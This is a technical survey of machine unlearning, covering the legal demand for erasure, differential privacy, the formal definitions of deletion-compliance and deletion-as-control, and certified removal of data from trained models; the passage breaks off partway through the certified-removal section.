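# Certified removal and approximate unlearning: formal definitions of deleting data from a trained model, and the procedures built to meet them

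## Why deleting a record does not delete it from a model

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that deals with removing the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Much of the demand for it comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which dates from 2016, gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have an organisation erase personal data about them. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gives consumers a similar right against businesses. An organisation can often meet such a request in its database quickly by erasing the person's row. But if it has already fitted a statistical model to that database, for example to predict who will repay a loan, erasing the row does not change the model.

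It is unclear whether the law also obliges the organisation to change the model. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, note that under the GDPR, processing that took place before a person withdrew consent stays lawful, which suggests that an organisation may keep the results. They add that this reading is problematic because the results can encode most of the original data, sometimes by accident.

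### What stays behind

Training computes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, from all the records together. The simplest case is a sum, an example used in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026). If an organisation has computed x₁ + … + xₙ, erasing Alice's number from the table leaves it in the total, but a single subtraction removes it. In most models, each parameter depends on every record through a long calculation, so Alice's contribution is not a separate number that can be subtracted.

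*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) calls the trail of data derived from a record the record's lineage. A member of Cao and Yang's lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search from his history. The paper also cites a more serious case, a model for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker who had the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Some of that accuracy could come from a general link between genes and dose that the model would have learned from other patients, and deleting one patient's record would not remove that link.

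Some large language models store particular training texts in their parameters, which researchers call memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that outsiders with no access to a model's internals have extracted hundreds of verbatim training passages, some of them sensitive, and that researchers could reconstruct nearly all the text of certain copyrighted books from openly downloadable models. Models memorise only portions of their training data, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Reproducing a training text does not prove that a model memorised it. In one comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), capable models reproduced training texts and matched texts from outside their training data at essentially the same rate, because they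 were copying from the prompt. Showing memorisation therefore requires a comparison with data the model never saw. Deletion raises a similar question about what the model would have been without the record.

### Retraining and its price

The obvious way to remove records from a model is to delete them from the training data, discard the model, and train a new one from scratch on the remaining data. The new model cannot contain anything from the deleted records because they played no part in its training. This method works for every learning algorithm.

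Retraining a model for every deletion request is also slow and can be expensive. Training logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a common iterative method takes time proportional to n·d·P, where n is the number of records, d the number of parameters and P the number of passes over the data. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, consider even this too slow when requests arrive one after another and need prompt answers. Cao and Yang found that retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, to remove one polluted sample took over a day on a real-world data set from Huawei. For modern deep learning models, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, estimate that a single training run takes several weeks and may cost millions of dollars.

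The difficulty of deletion is therefore computational. With unlimited computing power, deletion would be easy, but privacy would still be hard. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with an algorithm that outputs its entire dataset. The algorithm supports deletion, because one can run it again without the deleted row, but it is not private.

### Training as a random map

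Let D be the training set, with n points, and let U be the forget set, the m points to be deleted. The retain set R is D without U. A learning algorithm A takes a dataset and returns a model with d parameters. A removal mechanism M takes the trained model A(D), the data and the forget set, and returns an updated model, ideally with much less computation than running A on R.

The training algorithm A is usually random. It may start from random parameter values or read the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data give two different models. A therefore assigns to each dataset a probability distribution over models, and a trained model is one draw from that distribution. Comparing one updated model with one retrained model proves little, because two retrained models would also differ. It makes more sense to compare the distribution of M's output with a reference distribution,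 usually that of A(R). Ginart and colleagues treat a deletion as exact when the two distributions are equal. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses a different reference, the output of the unlearning procedure when it starts from a model trained on R and has nothing to forget.

Most of the algorithms rely on a little calculus. Training searches for parameters w that make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. For linear models a common choice is

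L(w; D) = Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is the answer the model should give, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the last term, with λ > 0, discourages large parameters. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes in each of the d directions, and at a minimum it is zero. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as w moves. A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed positive amount, like a bowl with no flat stretches. Such a loss has exactly one minimiser, w*. If ℓ is convex, the λ term makes the whole loss strongly convex.

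With these pieces one can write down what erasing a row leaves behind. At w* the pulls of all n records cancel, so the gradient over D is zero. Now take the forget set out of the loss and leave w* where it is. The gradient over R is

∇L(w*; R) = −Σ_U (∇ℓᵢ + λw*)

which is the forget set's own contribution with its sign reversed. The trained model is out of balance by exactly what the deleted records put in. Strong convexity also limits how far this can move the answer. If no record's gradient is longer than C, the minimiser over R lies within 2mC/(λ(n − m)) of w*. With a thousand records, λ = 0.1, C = 1 and one deletion, that distance is at most 0.02.

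The loss of a neural network can have many local minima, so none of this reasoning carries over directly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, reports that most unlearning theory covers only convex training objectives and low-dimensional settings, and that the certifiability of most methods is still poorly understood.

### Indistinguishability and differential privacy

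Equality of distributions is a lot to ask of a cheap procedure, so most definitions settle for closeness. Two distributions P and Q over models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set T of possible models,

P(T) ≤ e^ε · Q(T) + δ  and  Q(T) ≤ e^ε · P(T) + δ.

With ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical. For small ε, e^ε is roughly 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows any event to become about 10% more likely. The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that a procedure that publishes one of n records in full, chosen at random, satisfies the condition with δ = 1/n. For this reason, δ is usually set far below 1/n.

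Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, applies this condition to learning. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if A(D) and A(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The guarantee is a property of the algorithm and holds for any dataset. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for tables from the 2020 census.

Three properties of differential privacy matter for deletion. First, further computation on a private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the data. Second, the guarantee is weaker for a group of m records, because ε grows to mε and δ grows even faster. Third, the guarantee weakens with repeated releases, so k outputs that are each (ε, δ)-private are together at worst (kε, kδ)-private. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact rate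 at which the guarantee weakens over repeated releases when one tolerates a slightly larger δ. Under the older bound that it improves on, a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to about ε = 5.3 if one accepts an extra 0.0001 in δ, compared with ε = 10 by simple addition.

If a model was trained with differential privacy, its developer can respond to a deletion request by doing nothing, because the model is already nearly the same as one trained without the record. Ginart and colleagues pointed out that to ignore a stream of requests safely, the developer must choose at training time how many people the guarantee will cover, and the noise grows with that number.

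### The Gaussian mechanism

The noise usually comes from a bell curve. Take any calculation f that turns a dataset into a vector of numbers. Its sensitivity Δ is the furthest that f can move, in ordinary Euclidean distance, when one record changes. The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(D) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. In the classical result, which Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, restate, the output is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

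σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε and δ between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001 this gives σ ≈ 8.7Δ.

The formula is wasteful, and it does not extend to large ε. Balle and Wang replaced it with an exact condition that holds for any ε. The mechanism is private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A computer finds the smallest σ that satisfies it. For the same ε and δ that is about 5.9Δ, less than half the variance of the classical formula.

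In the earlier example of a model trained on a thousand records, one deletion moves the minimiser by at most 0.02. If 0.02 is the sensitivity, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.12. With d = 100 parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of about 1.2, sixty times the largest shift that one record could have caused. This length grows with the square root of d, which is a large part of why private training hurts accuracy and why researchers wanted a method that loses less accuracy to handle the few people who do ask for deletion.

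### What ε means to an observer

A value such as ε = 1 is hard to judge by itself. It becomes easier as a limit on a test. Suppose an observer receives a model and must decide whether it came from P, where the record had an influence, or from Q, where the record was never there. The observer can raise a false alarm, announcing an influence that does not exist, or miss a real one. Kairouz and colleagues proved that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible test obeys

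(false alarms) + e^ε · (misses) ≥ 1 − δ  and  e^ε · (false alarms) + (misses) ≥ 1 − δ.

The argument concerns only the two distributions, so it also applies to a deletion and its reference. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, so the second inequality caps the detection rate at e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. For an observer who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the cap is 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.0001, or about 13.6%. Blind guessing at the same false-alarm rate would give a detection rate of 5%. The table gives the tighter of the two caps for other values of ε.

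| ε | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate at 5% false alarms (δ = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 37.0% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

By ε = 3 the promise has mostly gone, and at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing.

The 99.97% cap on an observer's success covers the worst mechanism that the definition permits. As Sarwate and colleagues explain, each actual mechanism has its own curve relating the two kinds of error, so an observer may succeed less often. With Gaussian noise tuned by the exact condition to ε = 8 and δ = 0.0001, the best possible test with a 5% false alarm rate detects about 58% of true cases. At ε = 1, it detects about 9%. Auditors can also attack a mechanism on chosen pairs of inputs and estimate how often the attack succeeds. As *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential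 Privacy* (2025) explains, such an audit yields a lower bound on the true ε. A large ε in a deletion guarantee is therefore weak evidence of protection, but it does not prove a leak.

### From 2015 to 2021

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. They were concerned with security as much as privacy, since an operator whose malware detector has been trained on an attacker's bad examples must be able to remove their effect quickly. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the operator subtracts its terms from those sums and recomputes the model. For the malware detector Zozzle, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

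In 2019, Ginart and colleagues at Stanford took up the problem of data deletion after the UK Biobank emailed one of them to say that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data. The Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, and scientists had already trained thousands of classifiers on them. The right result of a deletion was fairly clear for a deterministic algorithm, but nobody had defined it for a randomised one, so the Stanford team supplied a definition.

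Around the same time, three groups worked separately on what deletion should mean. Garg and colleagues, who are cryptographers, asked how an honest data collector can know that its whole system, including what outsiders have seen of it, complies with the right to be forgotten. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, asked whether anyone could distinguish a model after removal from one that had never observed the data. James Zou of Stanford, working with Ginart and colleagues on one paper and with Izzo and colleagues on another (2021), asked how little computation the update can take.

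Cohen and colleagues sort definitions of data deletion by whether full retraining meets them. Retraining meets the definitions of Ginart and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, which take it as the ideal. It does not meet the definition of Garg and colleagues, because retraining cannot take back what the data collector has already shown to others.

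## Deletion-compliance: the definition of Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan

Erasing data can leave a trace even where no model is involved. Suppose a server stores its users' files one after another on a disk and wipes one of them on request. Anyone who inspects the disk can tell from the gap that a file existed and how large it was. If each user's files sit side by side, they may also be able to tell whose it was. Garg and colleagues therefore require that, after a deletion, the whole system look as it would have looked if the person had never sent the data.

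### A real run and an ideal run

The definition models three parties as programs that exchange messages with one another. X is the data collector. Y is the deletion requester, who sends data to X and later wants it deleted. Z is the environment, which represents everyone else, including X's other users, its business partners and anyone trying to show that it doesn't comply. People send data to X through a protocol π, which can be as simple as submitting one record, and a matching protocol π_D undoes one earlier use of π. Each use of π produces a deletion token, which a later request uses to identify the interaction to undo.

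In the real execution, Z acts first and largely decides who acts when. Z may send X anything, including malformed messages, and may tell Y what to do. Y must follow the protocols honestly and can request deletion only of what it sent. When Z declares the run over, Y requests deletion of whatever remains, so by the end it has asked X to delete everything it sent. The ideal execution is the same except that a silent party, Y₀, replaces Y.

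At the end of each run, the definition looks at X's memory together with Z's view, which means every message that Z sent or received, along with Z's own random choices. It needs both. If the test covered only the memory, X could sell Y's data to a stranger, wipe its own copy and pass. If it covered only Z's view, X could keep everything and say nothing. Definition 2.2 of the paper then requires that for every event T concerning X's memory and Z's view,

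|P_real(T) − P_ideal(T)| ≤ γ(λ).

The largest such gap over all events T is the statistical distance between the two runs. In the terms of the previous section, the runs must be (0, γ)-indistinguishable. Here λ is a security parameter, such as the length in bits of the random passwords that X hands out, and is unrelated to the λ in the earlier loss function. The error γ must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. For example, 2^−λ is negligible but 1/λ is not, which matters for the machine-learning results below.

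The condition must hold for every Y and every Z that run in polynomial time. The version just given is statistical deletion-compliance, which holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. Perfect deletion-compliance is stronger and sets γ to zero. Computational deletion-compliance is weaker and counts only the differences an observer could find in polynomial time, so a system can meet it using an encryption scheme that nobody has broken yet.

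### Why the collector is honest

The model assumes that X is honest. A dishonest collector could always keep a secret copy, so in general no protocol can prove to Y that the data are gone. Exceptions include cases where the collector's storage is known to be limited or the data are quantum. The definition also doesn't specify which requests a collector should honour, and applies only once the collector has decided to delete. For example, a company may have to keep a payment record that is evidence in a trial.

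A footnote in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap in the definition that exists even with an honest collector. The formal model gives X a supply of random bits that it can reread at any time and that do not count as part of its memory. X could use those bits as a secret key to encrypt its whole memory, which would then look random to an inspector but remain readable to X. Cohen and colleagues close the gap by letting X read each random bit only once, so X must store any key it wants to reuse in the memory that the definition examines.

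### Why the requester may not talk to outsiders

Z can send messages to Y, but Y can never send any to Z. The reason is easier to see with a collector X that turns each user's real name into a pseudonym, using a secret scrambling function that anyone who holds the secret can reverse. A user registers under a real name, receives the pseudonym pd, and then opens a second account with pd as the name. The user later asks X to delete the first account, and X deletes it completely. But pd is still in X's memory as the name on the second account, and X can unscramble it to get the real name back.

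X could not have known that the two accounts were connected, so it seems unfair to count this as a failure. The model's rules exclude this case. Y must request the deletion of everything Y sent, so if Y opened both accounts, both are deleted. The second account could remain only if Z had opened it, but Z never learns pd because Y cannot send it to Z.

The restriction is also needed because almost any useful service acknowledges what its users send. If Y could tell Z about the acknowledgement, Z's view would differ between the two runs whatever X did, and no such service could comply.

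### Why statistical distance is enough

Differential privacy cannot use statistical distance as its measure. Its guarantee must cover a change to any one record, and n such changes can turn any dataset of n records into any other. If each change moves the output distribution by a negligible distance, the distribution is nearly the same for all datasets, and the output carries almost no information about the data. A looser limit of 1/n per change would allow the procedure from the previous section that publishes a random record in full. Differential privacy therefore limits the factor by which each change can multiply the probability of any set of outputs to e^ε.

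Deletion-compliance places no such limit on what X may hold. Until Y asks for deletion, X's memory may depend on Y's data in any way, and X can return that data to Y on demand. The distance has to be small only after X has had a chance to act on the deletion request. A collector can therefore be useful and still have a negligible error, and some collectors have an error of exactly zero.

### What the definition requires of a system

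Garg and colleagues work through a simple service in which a user can store one item, look it up later and delete it. The obvious tool, an ordinary dictionary (a data structure that stores each value under a key), does not meet the definition. Many hash tables, a common way of building dictionaries, mark a deleted entry's place with a "tombstone" instead of clearing it. Someone who inspects the table can see that an entry was there and, as Cohen and colleagues note, can learn the deleted item's hash value, a number computed from its key.

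The remedy is a history-independent data structure, an idea that Daniele Micciancio introduced in 1997 and Moni Naor and Vanessa Teague developed in 2001. Any two sequences of operations that produce the same contents must also produce the same probability distribution over the physical state of memory. Inserting an item and then deleting it therefore has the same effect on memory as never inserting it. A sorted list has this property because its layout depends only on its contents, but each update can take time proportional to the list's length. In 2007, Guy Blelloch and Daniel Golovin described a history-independent hash table whose operations take constant time on average.

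History independence is not sufficient, because outsiders can also interfere. If X lets anyone who knows Y's user name look up Y's item, Z can read it before the deletion, and Z's view then differs from the ideal run. Even without the lookup function, Z could store something under Y's name. When Y later asks X to delete Y's data, Z's item would disappear too, which would show that Y had used X. A password that Y chose in advance does not protect against an adversary who already knows it, so X must generate a fresh random password for every item it stores.

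With both measures in place, the storage service complies (Theorem 3.1). The proof first shows that Z's view is the same in the two runs unless Z guesses one of Y's passwords. It then shows that if the view is the same, Z's operations are too, and since Y has deleted everything that Y inserted, history independence ensures that the memory has the same distribution. The only error comes from guessing. With 128-bit passwords, a billion guesses by Z against a billion of Y's items would have at most about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of a hit.

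The definition also prevents X from selling Y's data or sharing it with anyone, because Z would then have seen something that it could not have seen in the ideal run. X must track where it uses each person's data so that it can find and delete it. X must also not keep any record that Y made a request.

This last requirement goes further than regulators do. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, recommends in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that organisations have a procedure for recording the erasure requests they handle. An organisation that kept such a log would fail Definition 2.2, because the log would have an entry in the real run and none in the ideal one. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unnecessarily strong for some applications, and suggest a variant in which the ideal run has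 a requester who sends the same kinds of messages with different contents. X could then keep a record that it had deleted something, but not of what it had deleted.

### Storage rented from another company

Many companies keep their customers' data on someone else's servers. None of them can comply with Definition 2.2, because the server owner is part of Z. Garg and colleagues define conditional deletion-compliance for this case. It assumes that the server owner, W, properly deletes whatever X asks it to delete, and compares the memories of X and the environment across the two runs, excluding what W saw.

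Their example collector, X, keeps only an index. When a user stores an item, X generates a random key, sends the item to W under that key and receives W's password for it. X records the key and password in its own history-independent dictionary. When the user asks for deletion, X looks up the entry, tells W to delete the item and then deletes the entry. Theorem 3.2 shows that this collector is conditionally compliant. If the deleted data later turn up somewhere in the system, W is at fault.

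This is close to the GDPR, which obliges an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about the erasure request. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, find the solution unsatisfactory because Z is meant to be an adversary that tries to learn about Y, and the conditional version has to assume that Z behaves well. The criticism is fair as a point about the formalism, but in practice X makes the same kind of assumption when it relies on a contract with a storage provider, and it can do little more than choose a provider that honours the contract.

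### Many requests, and a summary that needs no update

Theorem 2.1 shows that the error for k requests together is at most k times the error for one, provided the people making them act independently, meaning that nobody's behaviour depends on what the collector X replied to somebody else. Patients who submit their records to a hospital would be an example of such people.

The proof silences the requesters one at a time. With all but one of the k requesters counted as part of Z, silencing the remaining one changes the memory and the view by at most the error for a single request. Repeating this step silences all k requesters, and the total change is at most the sum of the k single-request errors. The requesters must be independent because otherwise moving some of them into Z would change how the others behave.

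Theorem 3.3 works out the error of ignoring requests when the output is differentially private. A research organisation collects records from volunteers and computes a summary of them with an ε-differentially private algorithm. When a volunteer withdraws, the organisation deletes the record and leaves the summary alone. For one deletion the error is at most

ε + 1/λ + (a term that shrinks roughly like 2^−λ).

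The ε comes from the summary, because changing one record shifts the distribution of an ε-private output by at most ε in statistical distance. The last term is the chance that someone guesses a key.

The 1/λ comes from timing. If the collector always computed its summary on receiving the thousandth record, Z could send 999 records and wait, and the summary would then exist only if Y sent one. The collector therefore picks its threshold at random from the λ whole numbers between λ + 1 and 2λ. When Y's record is present, the proof pairs a threshold of, say, 1,500 with a threshold of 1,499 in the ideal run, because both runs reach their thresholds at the same moment. Only one threshold can be left without a partner, and the collector picks it with probability 1/λ. The summary always uses exactly λ records, chosen at random from those in storage, because a private algorithm is allowed to reveal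 how many records it used.

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 128, the error is about 0.018 for one deletion and at most 0.18 for ten independent ones. An observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate could then detect one deletion at most 6.8% of the time, and a group of ten at most 22.8%. After 56 requests the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee.

These settings are impractical because λ is also the number of records in the summary. The usual way to make a count 0.01-private adds noise with a typical size of 100, which is nearly as large as a count of 128 people. With λ = 100,000, the same noise is only a tenth of a percent of the number of records, and the error for one deletion is almost exactly 0.01, but the bound still reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, at the hundredth request. The true loss is smaller. For the summary alone, a hundred deletions at ε = 0.01 give ε = 1 for the group, which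 keeps the statistical distance below about 0.46. That is still a weak guarantee when only one volunteer in a thousand has withdrawn.

### A collector that trains a model

The last construction in the paper (Theorem 3.4) trains a model and relies on an exact deletion operation in the sense of Ginart and colleagues. The collector gathers records in a dictionary under random keys, trains the model when the number of records reaches a random threshold between λ and 2λ, and stores it. For each deletion request, the collector runs the deletion operation on the model and removes the record from the dictionary.

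For one deletion the error is at most 1/λ plus the tiny guessing term. The bound has no ε term because the updated model has exactly the right distribution. At λ = 128 the bound is about 0.008 for one deletion and 0.08 for ten, and at λ = 100,000 it is about 0.00001 for one. Neither this collector nor the one with the private summary strictly satisfies Definition 2.2, because 1/λ is not negligible, but the theorems bound the size of the failure.

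A more serious limit is that nobody outside can use the model. The environment Z receives only random keys from this collector. Godin and Lamontagne point out that the collector has no public interface for predictions, because predictions could carry information about Y's data to Z. If X published the model, Z would hold A(D) in the real run and A(R) in the ideal run, and retraining later would not take the first model back from Z. The two runs could be close only if A(D) and A(R) were already close when X published. This is a requirement on the training algorithm much like differential privacy, so deletion-compliance for a model with public users depends mostly on what happens before anyone asks for deletion.

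### Confidentiality or control

This is the basis of the main objection to the definition. Godin and Lamontagne observe that a single bit of information about Y reaching Z is enough to tell the two runs apart. Social networks and messaging apps exist to pass information between users, so they can never comply, however carefully they delete. Garg and colleagues accept this consequence because, in their view, a collector that reveals data to others can no longer delete it everywhere it went, and so cannot honestly promise deletion.

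Godin and Lamontagne propose a weaker definition that leaves Z's view out of the comparison. It requires that a simulator, a program that receives only Z's view, can produce something indistinguishable from X's memory after the deletion. X can then keep only information about Y that outsiders already have. Cohen and colleagues object that this permits too much. A message board that records who has read which post could keep Alice's post forever once Bob has read it. A collector that published its entire memory would comply automatically, since the simulator could copy it.

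"Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten" calls the definition of Garg and colleagues deletion-as-confidentiality and proposes its own, deletion-as-control. Under deletion-as-control, the data collector X may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, X's memory and future behaviour may depend on her data only through the effect the data have already had on other people.

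In the real run, X interacts with Y and Z until it has processed Y's deletion request. In the replay, a fresh copy of X receives exactly the messages that Z sent in the real run, with no Y present. The copy's random bits come from a simulator, which is given Z's messages, X's original random bits and X's final memory. X satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if some simulator meets two conditions for every Y and Z. The random bits it supplies must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from truly random ones, and with probability at least 1 − δ the replay must end with exactly the same memory as the real run, so that X's memory can be plausibly explained without Y.

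In a toy example from the paper, the collector X starts with a random string of bits r and combines every message it receives with the string by exclusive or (XOR), which flips a bit wherever the message has a 1. X ignores deletion requests, so at the end its memory is r combined with Y's messages and Z's messages. The simulator supplies r combined with Y's messages as the starting string for the replay. This string is as random as r, and the replay ends in the same state. X passes with ε = δ = 0 although it has deleted nothing, which is reasonable because its memory would have been uniformly random whatever Y had sent.

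Deletion-as-control and deletion-as-confidentiality lead to opposite conclusions about a public message board. Suppose Alice posts something, Bob copies it into his own post, and Alice asks for deletion. X removes Alice's posts from its history-independent storage. This satisfies deletion-as-control, and Bob's copy stays because his message is among those replayed. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, X had already failed when Bob read the post. Cohen and colleagues compare four services this way.

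| Service | Deletion-as-confidentiality | Simulator definition of Godin and Lamontagne | Comparison with retraining | Deletion-as-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private file storage | can comply | can comply | does not apply | can comply |
| Public message board | impossible | allows keeping everything | does not apply | can comply |
| Model trained once and published | can comply | allows keeping everything | can comply | can comply |
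| Public phone directory with usage statistics | impossible | allows keeping everything | does not apply | can comply |

The published model can comply with deletion-as-confidentiality only through private training, for the reason given above. The phone directory needs two methods to comply with deletion-as-control. X deletes the person's listing from history-independent storage and does not change the usage counts, because it computed them with differential privacy.

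Deletion-as-confidentiality is not strictly stronger than deletion-as-control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the first implies the second for requesters who never talk to Z and who delete only when Z tells them to, and two contrived collectors show that the implication can fail for other requesters. One collector ignores a user's deletion request if somebody else has sent it that user's secret channel number. It passes the confidentiality test perfectly, because the rules there forbid Y to give Z the number. Under deletion-as-control Y may do so, and Y's data then stay in memory. The other collector gives each user a random number t and delays the deletion if it holds exactly t entries when the request arrives. Z decides when a confidentiality run ends but does not know t, so Z will rarely end the run at that moment. Y knows t and can wait until the collector holds t entries. These examples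 show that forbidding Y to talk to Z, which lets the pseudonym service pass, also hides some genuine failures.

The choice between the two definitions matters for machine learning. Cohen and colleagues extend history independence to requests that depend on X's earlier replies, and prove that the extended version implies deletion-as-control. A company that publishes a model and retrains it from scratch after each deletion can therefore satisfy deletion-as-control, but not deletion-compliance. A company that trains with differential privacy can ignore deletion requests and still satisfy both definitions.

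Ignoring deletion requests becomes harder to defend when many people make them. If all n people in a training set ask for deletion, a definition based on comparison with retraining would require a model about as good as one trained on nothing. Under deletion-as-control, a privately trained model can stay as accurate as before. Each person keeps an individual guarantee, but a large group has almost none. Cohen and colleagues think this fits the GDPR, which gives the right to erasure to individuals. They make an exception for data that a company collected without proper consent. In a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission for the first time applied algorithmic disgorgement, which makes a company give up what it gained from improperly obtained data, including models. Cohen and colleagues argue that private training should not protect a company from such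 an order.

Cohen and colleagues also concede that a failure of deletion-as-control does not correspond to any particular attack. It means that X's memory cannot be plausibly explained without Alice, which is harder to convey to a judge or a customer than "someone could tell that you had been here". Their results on combining several collectors are also limited so far. For a medical archive or a private file store, where no outsider should see the data, the older definition gives a stronger guarantee that is easier to understand, but it gives no guarantee for a forum.

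### What European law asks of a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR lists six grounds on which a person can demand erasure of personal data and five exceptions, one of them for scientific research. Whether a request reaches a model therefore depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves this to national regulators, case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining their data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. If operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. Otherwise people can request erasure and regulators can order it, which, as Velli (2024) notes, may be technically complex for AI models. Kagan, a lawyer at Fox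 Rothschild, reads the opinion as allowing regulators to order the deletion of an entire model if that is proportionate. The EDPB's test differs from every definition in this section because it concerns what someone could get out of the model and makes no comparison with a world in which the person never took part. A model could pass it without any deletion, and a model retrained without Alice could still fail it because of the people who remain. More recent guidance has not settled the matter. A survey of 764 organisations by 32 regulators, published by the EDPB in February 2026, found that organisations struggle to delete data from back-ups and that some use weak anonymisation instead of deleting, but none of the seven recurring problems it identified concerns trained models.

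## Certified removal: the definition of Guo and colleagues, and its variants

Deletion-compliance covers everything a data collector stores and everything outsiders have seen. Machine-learning researchers mostly use narrower definitions that cover only the model. Under these definitions, a deletion succeeds if nobody who receives the updated model can tell, beyond a stated margin, that the deleted record was ever in the training data.

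### Exact deletion

Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition of this kind for randomised training. A data deletion operation for a learning algorithm A takes the dataset D, the trained model A(D) and the index of one record, and returns a model. For every dataset and every record, this model must have the same distribution as A(R), where R is D without that record.

This is stricter than requiring a model that retraining could have produced. Suppose training on R ends at one of two models, a or b, with equal probability. A deletion procedure could return a if the deleted patient had a certain disease and b otherwise. Retraining could have produced either model, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, point out that some work on unlearning uses only the weaker condition.

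Ginart and colleagues let a model include metadata, such as partial results that training saves to speed up later deletions. The metadata are part of A(D), so after a deletion they too must have the distribution that retraining without the deleted record would produce. A procedure that corrected the published parameters but left the record's contribution in a saved subtotal would fail.

They also mention approximate data deletion, a relaxed version that only limits the distance between the two distributions, and leave its full treatment to later work. Guo and colleagues independently built their definition on a limit of this kind.

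### The definition, quantifier by quantifier

Guo and colleagues start from a learning algorithm A and a removal mechanism M, which receives the trained model, the whole dataset and the record x to remove. M performs ε-certified removal for A if, for every dataset D, every record x in D and every set T of possible models,

e^−ε ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The relaxed form, (ε, δ)-certified removal, requires only that M(A(D), D, x) and A(R) be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, again for every D and every x.

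The condition must hold for every dataset and every record, so the probabilities come only from the random choices of A and M. A procedure that works on typical data but fails on unusual data does not qualify. A patient with a rare disease can shift a model far more than an average patient, so a guarantee that held only on average could fail that patient.

The set T stands for any test an observer might run. Because the condition holds for each D and x separately, the observer can design T knowing the deleted record and all the others. As with differential privacy, the guarantee extends to anything computed from the model, including its predictions.

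The inequality has to hold in both directions. Consider a mechanism that retrains nine times out of ten and otherwise returns the old model unchanged. Every outcome of retraining is at least 0.9 times as likely under this mechanism as under retraining itself, so P(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) holds with ε ≈ 0.11, even though one request in ten has no effect. The reverse inequality fails for every ε, because the old model has probability 0.1 under M and, in general, probability zero under retraining. The mechanism therefore meets the definition only if δ is at least 0.1.

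The guarantee holds only if the observer doesn't know the random draws it relies on. If the only randomness came from a model's starting parameters, anyone who knew them could repeat the training and compare the results. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore use a stricter version in which the observer knows the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The outputs must be indistinguishable for every choice of starting parameters and data order, so only the noise added along the way can hide the deleted records.

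### Retraining, private training and nearest neighbours

Retraining on R satisfies the definition with ε = 0, since the two distributions are then the same. Guo and colleagues call this mechanism trivial and look for others that run in time proportional to n or less.

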